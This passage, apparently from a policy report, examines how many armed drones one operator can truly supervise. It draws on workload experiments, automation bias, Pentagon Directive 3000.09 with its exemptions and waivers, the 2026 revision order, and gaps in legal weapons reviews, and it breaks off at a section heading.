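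The "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset and chose tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, without steering any vehicles. The software could pick suitable vehicles, which then planned their own routes. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compares this to a quarterback selecting a play. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Over 12 shifts, about 3 percent of 12,181 usable estimates were in the overload range.

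Some periods were much harder than that average. On 16 November important visitors came to watch, and the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload. After most of the visitors had left, about 95 percent of the estimates were normal. But the longest overload of the shift came in this calmer period, when the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. It lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. An operator with nine armed drones in the earlier example would receive one or two engagement decisions in that time. *GURU* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in engineering and operations, likewise stresses that the workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

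The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate the visual workload, which one of the two commanders rated the largest part of the job. But the commander on 16 November was very stressed, and stress raises the heart rate, so it probably accounted for some of the apparent overload. Both commanders had also been on the project since 2017, which makes them unusually well trained. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and relayed messages, so one person did not do all the work.

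Nobody had to judge a target, which is a bigger limitation for the question of lethal force. DARPA had put printed codes on walls and boxes to represent civilians, hostile fighters, bombs and other things. A robot's camera read the code, and the software looked up what it stood for. The trial therefore did not test whether people could tell civilians from fighters, the task at which the Predator crew in Uruzgan had failed. It is good evidence that a trained commander can send a hundred robots around a town, but it provides no evidence that the same commander could decide which people the robots should attack.

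### Lower numbers from civil aviation

Civil researchers have given much lower numbers, although their aircraft carry no weapons. In January 2026 NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology presented research on stations for controlling several drones at once. Aerospace America reports that the researchers ran simulations in which one person monitored several aircraft, and also showed operators static mock-ups of a display for ten. The operators said monitoring ten would significantly reduce the attention they could give across the station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

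Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, concluded from it that more than four aircraft would be problematic. This is useful advice from people who had tried the job, but it is weaker evidence than a measured limit, because the researchers did not keep adding aircraft until operators started making serious mistakes. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA co-authors, warned that the number one operator can manage depends on what the operator has to do.

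In July 2026 Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, announced that one supervisor could safely manage three aircraft. Wisk and NASA had tested this in four days of simulated flights near San Francisco. Brinkmann, who covered the announcement for the same magazine, reports that some scenarios included more than one emergency at a time, and that a Wisk manager mentioned lower operating costs as a benefit. According to Aerospace Testing International, the teams measured workload, response times and awareness of the situation. The published accounts include Wisk's conclusion but no scores, so it is hard to tell how close the supervisors were to their limit.

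Even in civil aviation, the number of aircraft can be a poor measure of an operator's workload. Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* describes a 2025 meeting of a NASA working group on this question. In one set of operations the group discussed, the amount of communication affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. A military operator who has to consult a ground commander, a lawyer and video analysts might therefore be able to supervise fewer drones than a delivery company's operator.

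### Overtrust and boredom

People who receive good advice from software tend to stop checking it. Researchers call this automation bias, or overtrust, and it leads directly to nominal supervision because operators come to approve the software's recommendations out of habit.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes work on armed drones that R. D. Dunlap presented in 2006. The simulated drones proposed a plan, including which targets to attack, and the operator could accept it, reject it or suggest another. Operators got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and with more automation they killed more things that were not targets. Dunlap tested up to eight drones per operator but limited the final design to four. The increase in wrong attacks is among the most relevant results in the early research, because most of the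 other experiments concerned workload or delays.

Requiring the operator to approve each action, instead of only giving them a veto, does not reliably keep human control from becoming nominal. In Ruff and colleagues' experiment, operators of up to four drones performed best when the software needed their approval. But Dunlap's operators also had to approve the plans, and they did so without thinking. Requiring approval also adds work, which can overload an operator who has many drones.

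A veto has its own dangers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Cummings and her colleagues treat the shootdowns as examples of automation bias, which was probably part of the cause. But the displays were also confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training. Even a crew that distrusted the computer might not have identified the aircraft correctly in 15 seconds.

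Too little work can also be a problem. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) explains that setting only high-level goals for robots reduces workload but often leaves people bored and less aware of what is happening. An operator with almost nothing to do might therefore pay better attention with another drone, so more vehicles may not always mean worse supervision. The risk of boredom does not support giving more drones to an operator who is already near 70 percent utilisation.

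### Whether better automation raises the safe number

Better automation will clearly raise these limits for flying, navigation and routine monitoring. *Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)* (Ljungren and McLaughlin, 2024) describes how a team on a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration listed the tasks that needed the operator's attention, automated what it could, and calculated how many drones one person could safely handle with the tasks that remained. The team then checked the number in simulators and real flights, using operators of varying ability. Ljungren and McLaughlin, who both work in the drone industry, expect further automation to allow more drones per operator.

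*GURU* notes that US civil rules limit a person to one small drone at a time without a waiver, which gave the team good reason to be careful. The FAA can therefore ask for a safety case before it allows more. A military could use the same method for armed drones and include judging targets among the tasks.

The gains from automation can be modest. In an urban search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found that letting robots plan for themselves raised fan-out from 1.66 to 2.30. By the formula, each robot's share of the person's time fell from about 60 percent to about 43 percent, so one person still could not properly manage three. Much better software exists now, so 2.30 should not be treated as a ceiling.

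The reply is less convincing for decisions about force because fan-out rises whenever decisions get faster, whatever the reason. In the earlier example, a display that halved the time for a proper check would double fan-out to almost 27, with no loss of control. But if the operator approves everything after five seconds because the software is usually right, fan-out rises to 240, which is a far larger improvement by the formula's measure.

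Software can also reduce the number of decisions that reach the operator. If it handled nine out of ten requests, the operator could cover about 133 drones at 90 seconds per decision. A person would still approve every attack if the software only rejected unsuitable targets. Human control would be weaker if the software approved the clearest targets itself, even though the operator's workload would be the same.

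More accurate software also makes the operator's job harder in one respect. An operator with nine drones in the example gets 27 requests an hour. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, a bad one comes up about every four hours. If one in a thousand is wrong, a bad one comes up about every 37 hours, or once in several shifts, and few people will still be looking carefully by then. There would be fewer wrong attacks overall, which may well be worth having. But the improvement would come from the software, and the force could not cite the operator as a reliable safeguard against the software's remaining errors.

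Recent work on AI assistance has mostly measured things other than how well people supervise. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised simulated drones with and without an AI assistant that interpreted the mission and suggested what to do. The participants rated their workload under both conditions and how reliable and clear the assistant seemed. These ratings are hard to interpret as evidence of good supervision, since a person may feel less busy either because the assistant is helpful or because they have stopped checking it.

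*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) does test accuracy, but on a task very different from targeting. People watch a simulated swarm for seven seconds, during which one drone disappears, and then report its colour. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) draws on work with emergency services in Denmark and Spain and presents a hopeful view of one operator supervising a fleet, provided that the operator can still authorise actions and find out what has gone wrong.

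A more useful experiment for armed drones would show operators realistic video of civilians and fighters, include some wrong proposals from the software, and keep adding drones until the operators began to approve attacks they should have stopped. It would have to run for whole shifts, because a half-hour session would reveal little about the effects of boredom. The result would depend on the software and the type of mission, so a force would need to repeat the test when either changed. But the people who set crew numbers would learn how many drones an operator can supervise before missing bad attacks, which they do not learn from the hundred robots at Fort Campbell or from NASA's advice about four aircraft.

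## The Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It applies to the whole department and covers designing and testing weapons as well as using them in combat. It sets no maximum number of armed vehicles that one person may supervise, no minimum crew, no limit on workload and no minimum time for deciding on an attack.

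The original edition (Department of Defense, 2012) does not appear to specify a number either. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new edition inadequate and also found that it did not radically change the policy.

The directive is more specific about the officials involved in reviewing weapons than about the people who will operate them. Senior review has two stages, each requiring the approval of three officials, and a working group supports these officials. The group's members must be federal employees or service members on active duty, and their own offices pay for their travel.

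A single limit for every weapon would be a bad rule, because the simulator experiments gave very different limits for different tasks and software. The directive's lack of one therefore proves little. A more sensible rule would require each weapons programme to set a limit for its own weapon, test it with realistic crews and get permission before exceeding it. Parts of the directive come close to requiring this.

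### The clauses nearest to a workload limit

The directive's central clause sets the standard of appropriate human judgment for the design of equipment. A drone with excellent controls can comply even if one tired operator has to watch forty of them. A separate clause requires people who authorise, direct or operate weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. A commander who overloads an operator may well breach that requirement, but the directive does not link appropriate care to operator workload.

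The directive's rules on interfaces, meaning the operator's screens and controls, are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". The interface must be readily understandable to a trained operator, give clear feedback on the state of the system and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These sensible requirements cover part of Horowitz and Scharre's test, but a display that meets all of them for one vehicle can still overwhelm an operator supervising twenty.

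The directive requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. This default helps when the operator is too busy to respond, because the weapon must then stop. It does not help if the weapon picks the wrong target within the intended time and area, because nothing would then trigger a stop or a request for input.

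The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy". It does not require any official to set a threshold for the performance of operators, such as the share of bad attacks they must be able to catch at a given workload.

The natural person to do so would be the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness. The directive gives this official two training duties, one covering individuals and the other including whole units and staffs. The armed services must certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise appropriate judgment. Training can make operators faster and more sceptical of the software, but a shift still has time for only so many decisions. The personnel under secretary also has no seat on the working group that supports senior review,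 although the offices for acquisition, research, law, AI and testing and four parts of the Joint Staff do.

The criteria for senior review are stronger. Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", which would presumably include the intended crew. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. Any such demonstration has to involve a particular number of operators and vehicles. The reviewers must also check that someone will monitor changes in use that could contribute to failures.

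The only clause about how much time an operator has to act is in the glossary. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator who can press the stop button only after the missile has hit the wrong vehicle cannot do this.

### The case that a limit is implied

These clauses support a respectable argument that the directive already limits vehicles per operator, without naming a number.

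Suppose a drone takes 20 seconds from choosing a target to striking it, and an operator needs eight seconds to examine the target and call off the attack. If two drones choose targets at the same moment, the operator finishes with the first after eight seconds and the second after 16. A third would take until 24 seconds, four seconds too late. The operator may be able to watch a dozen of these drones while nothing is happening, but can supervise only two simultaneous attacks. A better display that cut the check to six seconds would raise the limit to three.

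If the force lets more drones than that attack at once, the operator cannot intervene in time, and the drones arguably no longer count as operator-supervised weapons under the directive. They would lose any exemption from senior review that depends on supervision, and reviewers would need a demonstration that the arrangement still allowed appropriate human judgment.

Once a weapon is in service, the directive also requires combatant commanders, who run American military operations in a region or field, to use it in a manner consistent with its design, testing, certification, operator training and doctrine. If the services tested a drone with four vehicles per operator and wrote its doctrine for four, a commander who assigned 12 would depart from all of these. Each weapon's tests would therefore limit how many vehicles one operator could control. The glossary offers some support for this,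 since it includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of the failures that designers must minimise. This treats overload as a design failure, so the department could not easily blame the operator for it.

Pentagon lawyers who wanted to stop a service from overloading its operators could make this argument today, but they would probably struggle to win if senior officials disagreed with them.

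Directive 3000.09 does not require testers to use the crew that the force will have in wartime. The word "realistic" suggests that they should, but the testing rules mention only adversaries, environments and cyberattacks, not crew numbers. A service could demonstrate good judgment in a test with one rested operator and two drones, and the directive does not address whether the same operator will have ten drones in a war. Separate acquisition rules on human systems integration cover crew and workload, but the directive does not incorporate them by name.

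A later increase in vehicles per operator would not clearly require a new review either. The directive lists the changes that can take a weapon outside its earlier approval: substantial differences in the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The list does not include the number of people supervising the weapon. New software that lets one person control more drones might qualify as a change in algorithms, but a commander who gives the same operator more of the same drones changes nothing on the list.

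The directive also relies heavily on terms that the Pentagon interprets for itself. It does not define "unacceptable levels of damage". In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk. This is defensible, because an armed force that accepted no risk could never fire. But a commander with too few operators can argue that the mission makes a higher risk acceptable, and the directive sets no numerical limit on that risk.

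The directive does not require anyone to measure workload, either. Without data on how long operators spend on each decision, or how many planted errors they catch, an official could not easily prove that a force had exceeded the implied limit. The directive may well imply this limit, but the limit would protect operators only if someone in authority wanted to enforce it.

### Weapons that skip senior review

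The reviewers' demand for a demonstration is the best protection the directive offers, so it matters which weapons avoid it. The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
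- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include some jammers.

In the second and third groups, the weapon may select only "materiel targets", in other words equipment.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that reviews form a floor. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review, as long as an operator formally selects each target, however carelessly. Senior review therefore applies to weapons that attack without an operator's approval, but not to a drone that needs approval from an overloaded operator. Such a drone still needs realistic testing, a usable interface and a legal review, but three officials from outside the service do not have to check that its operators exercise judgment.

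The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon offers a possible answer. Such a weapon's software may find, track and prioritise targets only if "operator control is retained over the decision to select" them. Someone could argue that an operator who approves everything unread has not retained control, and that the weapon has become autonomous in practice. But the definition also depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do, and it includes no test to distinguish real selection from reflexive approval. A programme office would therefore have little reason to reclassify its own drone.

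A weapon whose software would let it attack alone can avoid senior review if the force intends to use it only semi-autonomously. The difference between the two uses may be small, as with Anduril's Altius, which waits for its operator's final decision. The policy addresses this problem by requiring combatant commanders to get specific approval before moving a weapon to an unapproved autonomous use. But this safeguard is a rule about conduct, and a commander who is losing drones to jamming or running out of operators would have strong reasons to ask for that approval.

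The definitions put one real limit on how much a single selection can cover. An operator may choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack it, but may not choose a general class, such as every tank of one model. An operator could therefore send fifty drones against one formation with a single decision and stay within the semi-autonomous category. This may be a good use of judgment, because the operator has one thing to assess instead of fifty. A very high number of vehicles per operator can thus be compatible with the rule and perhaps with real control.

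The exemption for defending crewed platforms fits weapons like the Phalanx gun on Navy ships. It is easy to accept when missiles are arriving and the ship would otherwise be lost. But it applies when the operator has the least time, and the equipment being targeted can have people in it. Patriot batteries shot down crewed aircraft by mistake in 2003.

Extending the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify on the same grounds, since there is nobody on board to save. It also matters more for cost, because a navy could in principle arm each uncrewed boat with a gun that fires automatically at approaching drones, put one distant supervisor in charge of many boats and skip senior review. The main protection would be the requirement that this supervisor be able to intervene in time, which the directive does not quantify.

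The directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that Pentagon guidance calls for a written record of each decision to exempt a weapon, and the reasons for it, before development and again before fielding. These records would show how often programmes rely on each exemption, but the directive does not require anyone to publish them.

### Waivers and past reviews

If a weapon needs senior review, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it "in cases of urgent military need". The under secretaries for policy, research, and acquisition and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may request a waiver. These four officials also conduct the reviews together, so the reviewers can ask their superior to waive a review. The directive does not define urgent need or say when a waiver expires.

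The waiver covers only the senior review and its criteria. The separate duties to design for human judgment, test realistically and complete a legal review remain. A weapon that gets a waiver mainly skips the check in which officials must verify, before fielding, that appropriate human judgment has been demonstrated. In an urgent war, they might have discovered during that check that there were too few operators.

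The defence act for fiscal 2026 created a duty to notify Congress of waivers. This makes it harder to grant a waiver quietly and gives the deputy secretary a reason to prepare to defend the decision, though Congress cannot veto it. The duty does much less to limit workload, because a force that raises the number of vehicles per operator breaks no numerical rule, so it needs no waiver and Congress receives no notice. The Air Force was in the same position when it let one pilot fly four Predators.

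Very little is known about how senior review has worked. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted in Lawfare. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Horowitz confirmed, before the 2023 rewrite, that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, which the Pentagon had created roughly a decade earlier.

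The record since then is mostly secret. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials stressed that they meant to be trustworthy but repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been, were or would be under review. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as still sharing little on the subject.

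The early absence of reviews has several plausible explanations. Perhaps nobody proposed a weapon that needed one, as the 2019 report suggests. Programmes may also have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Or the directive may have put people off, since Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, inside and outside the Pentagon, that it banned certain kinds of weapons. If programme managers believed this, the policy was for a while stricter in practice than on paper. Advocates of the 2023 edition told Breaking Defense that its flowchart and working group would help developers navigate the process. That may well bring more weapons to review, but it probably also removes some of the restraint that the misperception caused.

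None of this is evidence of a minimum staffing level. Such evidence would have to include a case in which reviewers rejected a weapon, or sent it back, because its operators had too much to supervise, and no such case is public. Even a complete list of approved weapons would not show whether the reviewers had asked how many vehicles each operator was watching during the demonstration.

### The order to rewrite the directive

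President Trump's NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, put all of these provisions up for revision. It allowed 90 days for an update, a period that ended on 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Officials could use the annual reviews to add a workload test as evidence accumulates, or to remove requirements they dislike.

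The memorandum does little to protect operators' attention. In the version the White House published, the update must keep pace with AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. These instructions do not mention human judgment over the use of force. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears once in the memorandum, in an accusation that America's competitors have little regard for such oversight.

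The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is weaker than the directive's existing definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, because corrective action can come after the damage. If the rewrite replaced the directive's wording with the memorandum's, the best textual basis for an implied workload limit would disappear. The memorandum does not order that substitution, and a careful drafter could keep both.

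Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) was concerned about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians, and whether enemies might provoke incidents with hastily fielded weapons so that allies would deny bases to American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to civilian harm. He did not ask how many weapons one operator would supervise, although that number could affect several of the answers. Gallego requested a reply by 26 June, and had heard nothing from Hegseth's office when NOTUS reported on the letter later that month.

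Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders do have strong reasons to reject drones that crash or attack their own side. His point is less reassuring about supervision, because if a drone is very reliable, a commander may conclude that its operator has little to do and can take on more drones.

The revision could also widen the directive's scope. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system and update its definitions to match. The current directive covers only weapon systems, so it largely excludes software that only recommends targets to a headquarters. A broader definition could extend the human judgment standard to the people who check those recommendations.

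It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Just Security was still discussing what an update should contain in late July, and no new edition, or report of one, is easy to find as of early December 2026. The department could have issued one without publicity, but the 2023 edition remains the latest available for judging the policy, and public documents don't show any changes made since.

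The motive for the rewrite is easier to identify, since the memorandum gives speed, not savings, as the reason. The Arms Control Association groups the memorandum with similar moves, including an order that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models and coercive measures against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, after it refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If the new text weakens supervision, the main cause will be a political choice, even if the armed services then use the freedom to use fewer people.

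### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June, five days after the memorandum. The draft's provisions on autonomy largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the main text.

The draft goes further than "appropriate levels of human judgment". As the Arms Control Association describes it, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in an attack or end it. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and would have to give controllers "adequate monitoring data" and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would write the existing review process into law. It would require the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposes to cut by two-thirds,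 to check that weapons work in realistic conditions.

Most of these provisions share the weakness of the directive's central clause, because they describe only what the weapon must make possible. A drone can allow supervision, have a stop button and send excellent data while its operator is busy with eleven other drones. Requiring more data might add to the operator's work if nobody considers who will read it.

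The requirement as described covers the weapon's reasons for selecting a target, but not what the operator did with the proposal. If the records also showed when each target appeared on the operator's screen and when the operator approved it, a pattern of three-second approvals would be strong evidence that supervision was nominal. This small change would help to detect nominal supervision far more than another statement of principle.

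The committee also wants a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because an overloaded operator's mistakes will often do no harm. If an operator approves a bad target but the drone loses its link or a colleague notices, the force would learn nothing from the mistake without a report. But the store would help only if reports included how many vehicles the operator was supervising at the time.

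The draft's other aims encourage larger fleets. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and recommends a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, with responsibility for doctrine and joint training. That command would be well placed to set crew numbers for each type of drone, but it would also have the job of getting as many drones as possible into service.

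The directive does not specify how many vehicles one operator may control, and neither does the draft, according to published accounts. The draft may not become law in its current form. The bill had not reached the Senate floor as of June, according to NOTUS, and its later progress is unclear. The House and Senate normally agree on a joint text of the defence act near the end of the year, and provisions from one committee are often changed or dropped in the process.

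## Legal weapons reviews and personal accountability

The Pentagon's directive sets no limit on how many armed vehicles one person may supervise, but other rules apply to a force that overloads its operators. Lawyers must review a weapon before the force uses it, acquisition officials must study how many people it needs, and commanders are responsible under the law of war for some of what their subordinates do. People who think human control will not fall below some minimum rely on all three rules. They probably cite the legal review most, though it has little to do with crews.

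### What a weapons reviewer has to decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to check every new weapon, means or method of warfare for uses that international law would prohibit. The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts it among the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime.

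Each state chooses its own procedure for reviewing weapons, and most do not publish it. Lawand (2006) could draw on published procedures from only six states for *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An updated guide is forthcoming, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*.

The United States never joined the Protocol, and its duty to review weapons rests on Pentagon policy, formalised in 1974. Army lawyers were already giving opinions on armour-piercing ammunition during the First World War. The Pentagon could in principle weaken its own policy. Two Army lawyers, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that even then some duty to assess weapons would remain, because states have promised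 not to use unlawful ones.

The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) described its practice in reply to a questionnaire from a Stockholm research institute. The reviewer considers three questions:

1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a class that the law specifically prohibits, such as blinding lasers?

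If the weapon passes, the reviewer looks for legal restrictions on that type of weapon, and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement.

An armed drone with an ordinary explosive warhead should easily pass a legal weapons review. The review's question about indiscriminate weapons is the one most relevant to operator workload, but it concerns weapons designed to attack civilians, such as the bombs Japan attached to free-floating balloons in the Second World War, and weapons too random to aim at a military target with confidence. A drone that reliably hits whatever its operator approves fits neither category, even if the operator often approves the wrong target.

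American reviewers generally leave the lawfulness of particular attacks to the people who carry them out. This is sensible, since a lawyer reviewing a missile cannot know what someone will fire it at five years later. But an operator's workload affects thousands of attacks and isn't a property of the weapon, so it fits neither the review of a weapon nor the judgment of a particular attack.

### Whether any procedure covers the crew

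One published procedure does mention staffing. A Department of the Navy (2011) instruction requires a command that wants a legal review of a weapon to send the lawyers a memorandum that includes "the manning level required for its use", and to explain exactly how sailors will use the system. A Navy lawyer would learn how many people the weapon is supposed to need, but the instruction includes no test of whether that number is enough.

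The Department of the Navy has since issued *SECNAVINST 5000.2G* (2022), which may treat the legal review differently. Its testing rules require a new test plan when a programme modifies a system's capabilities, but not when it replaces parts without changing performance. Assigning more drones to each sailor does not clearly fit either case.

The other services have asked for less. U.S. Air Force lawyers were to receive a general description of the weapon, its intended use and its expected effects. The 2011 version of the Air Force instruction excluded legal issues about how the force employs a weapon from the review. The Army's 1979 regulation called for a description of the mission and of what the weapon does on impact. Its successor, the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), also covers off-the-shelf and rapid purchases, so cheap drones bought in a hurry still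 need a review.

The definition of a weapon creates another gap. The Navy and Air Force rules that the Pentagon described in 2017 excluded launch platforms, such as ships and aircraft, from the definition. A drone that dives into its target is plainly a weapon, but a Reaper is arguably a platform. If so, the lawyers would review its missiles but not the number of Reapers per pilot.

Outside the United States, the ICRC's guide defines the scope of a weapons review most broadly. Lawand includes how a force will use a weapon under its doctrine, tactics and operating procedures. Yet the guide's long list of evidence covers the weapon's design, accuracy, injuries and environmental effects, but not operator workload. It recommends consulting legal, military, medical, technical and environmental experts, but not specialists in human performance.

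The national procedures in the guide are similar:

- Australia's 2005 instruction has defence agencies supply the reviewer with ballistics information and assessments of weapons effects.
- The Netherlands set up an advisory committee on conventional weapons in 1978.
- Norway's committee includes operational planners, who might at least know how large the crew will be.
- Britain had not given the ICRC its instructions by 2006. A description that its Ministry of Defence published in 2016 consists mainly of legal tests like the American ones.

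None of these published rules appears to require a reviewer to consider workload or vehicles per operator.

A determined reviewer could still consider operator workload. The guide lists "the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism" among the facts to examine. If a drone depends on an operator's check to avoid attacking the wrong people, the operator is part of that mechanism, and its reliability depends on how busy the operator is. The reviewer could refuse to sign without figures on how many bad targets operators catch at the planned workload. The ICRC (2026) has since warned that swarms and the use of AI in targeting risk eroding existing legal limits, which is a good reason to read the guide this way. But this is an interpretation, and a reviewer under pressure to approve the weapon does not have to adopt it.

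### Reviewed with two vehicles, fielded with twenty

Suppose the US Army buys a small attack drone, and its lawyers approve the weapon on the understanding that one operator will supervise two drones. As in the earlier example, each drone proposes a target every 20 minutes and a proper check takes 90 seconds. The operator then spends 3 of every 20 minutes checking targets, or 15 percent of the time.

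Two years later the unit is short of people and gives each operator 20 drones. Proper checks would now require 1,800 seconds of work in every 1,200-second period. An operator who never pauses has 60 seconds for each request. In several experiments, performance dropped when operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. An operator who stays below that level has at most 42 seconds for each request, less than half the time a proper check needs.

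The lawyers would probably not have to review the weapon again. Under the Army's rules, as McKee and Colclough describe them, the original opinion lapses if soldiers alter a weapon already in service so much that its purpose or likely effects become substantially different. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy likewise ties legal reviews to the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of a weapon. Nobody has modified the drone, which has the same warhead and intended targets as before. A lawyer who wanted a new review could still argue that its effects have changed, since more attacks will now hit the wrong people.

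One person could probably not run 20 drones without new control software, and installing it might well trigger a review. The lawyers could then raise the operator's workload as a concern, but they would still be answering the same three questions, and the drone would still pass.

The ICRC's guide gives a somewhat better result, because the reviews it describes cover methods of warfare as well as weapons, and a doctrine of 20 drones per operator is arguably a new method. However, a state has to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use. That would include a ratio written into doctrine, but might not include one that a desperate unit improvised in wartime. American policy does not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, although Pentagon lawyers conduct them where they think it appropriate.

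A worried reviewer could also have sought limits on the weapon's use at the start. Lawand recommends that reviewers attach conditions to their approval where a weapon could be unlawful in some situations, and that the force write those conditions into its operating procedures. "No more than two drones per operator" could be such a condition. An American reviewer generally cannot impose one alone, but can recommend it. The Pentagon generally keeps its legal reviews confidential, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out if a commander ignored the recommendation.

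The proposed reforms aim to speed up legal reviews. McKee and Colclough start from a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the targeting software stops recognising the tanks, and soldiers need an update within hours. They call the Army's centralised review process a "single point of failure" and suggest letting lawyers in the field do initial reviews. They also want a stricter definition of a substantial modification.

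Moving reviews closer to the fighting could help address operators' workload, because a lawyer near them may notice that they are overwhelmed. But that lawyer also advises the commander who is short of operators. A narrower definition of modification would also make a change in staffing even less likely to count as one.

### Human systems integration

The Pentagon does employ specialists who study workload, in the part of weapons acquisition called human systems integration, which also covers crew numbers, training and interfaces. A 2022 Pentagon instruction requires programme managers to plan for it. The specialists divide the operator's job into tasks, estimate the time and attention each one takes, and test the results with representative users, which would reveal the 42 seconds if done properly.

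However, the exercise aims to get good performance from the whole system at an acceptable lifetime cost, and crews are a large part of that cost. A fleet of 1,000 drones with two drones per operator would need 500 operators on duty. If five people share each position around the clock and each costs $150,000 a year, they would cost $375 million a year. With 20 drones per operator, they would cost $37.5 million. A programme manager who can save over $300 million a year has a strong incentive to decide that a better display and a longer training course will make up for having 2,250 fewer operators.

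Sometimes that decision will be right. Better displays do reduce the time a check takes, and keeping operators whom the software has made unnecessary would be wasteful. But the manager can weigh a specialist's finding about workload against price and schedule. A legal objection is harder to override, because Pentagon policy does not let a manager buy an illegal weapon to save money. Since the lawyers do not have to consider workload, a manager can still overrule the specialists who do in order to save money.

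One improvement would be to include the workload study in the lawyers' file and have the legal opinion state the maximum number of vehicles per operator it covers. It would then be clear if a later increase exceeded what the lawyers had approved. The Navy's 2011 memorandum already had a suitable place for this information.

### Feasible precautions with too few people

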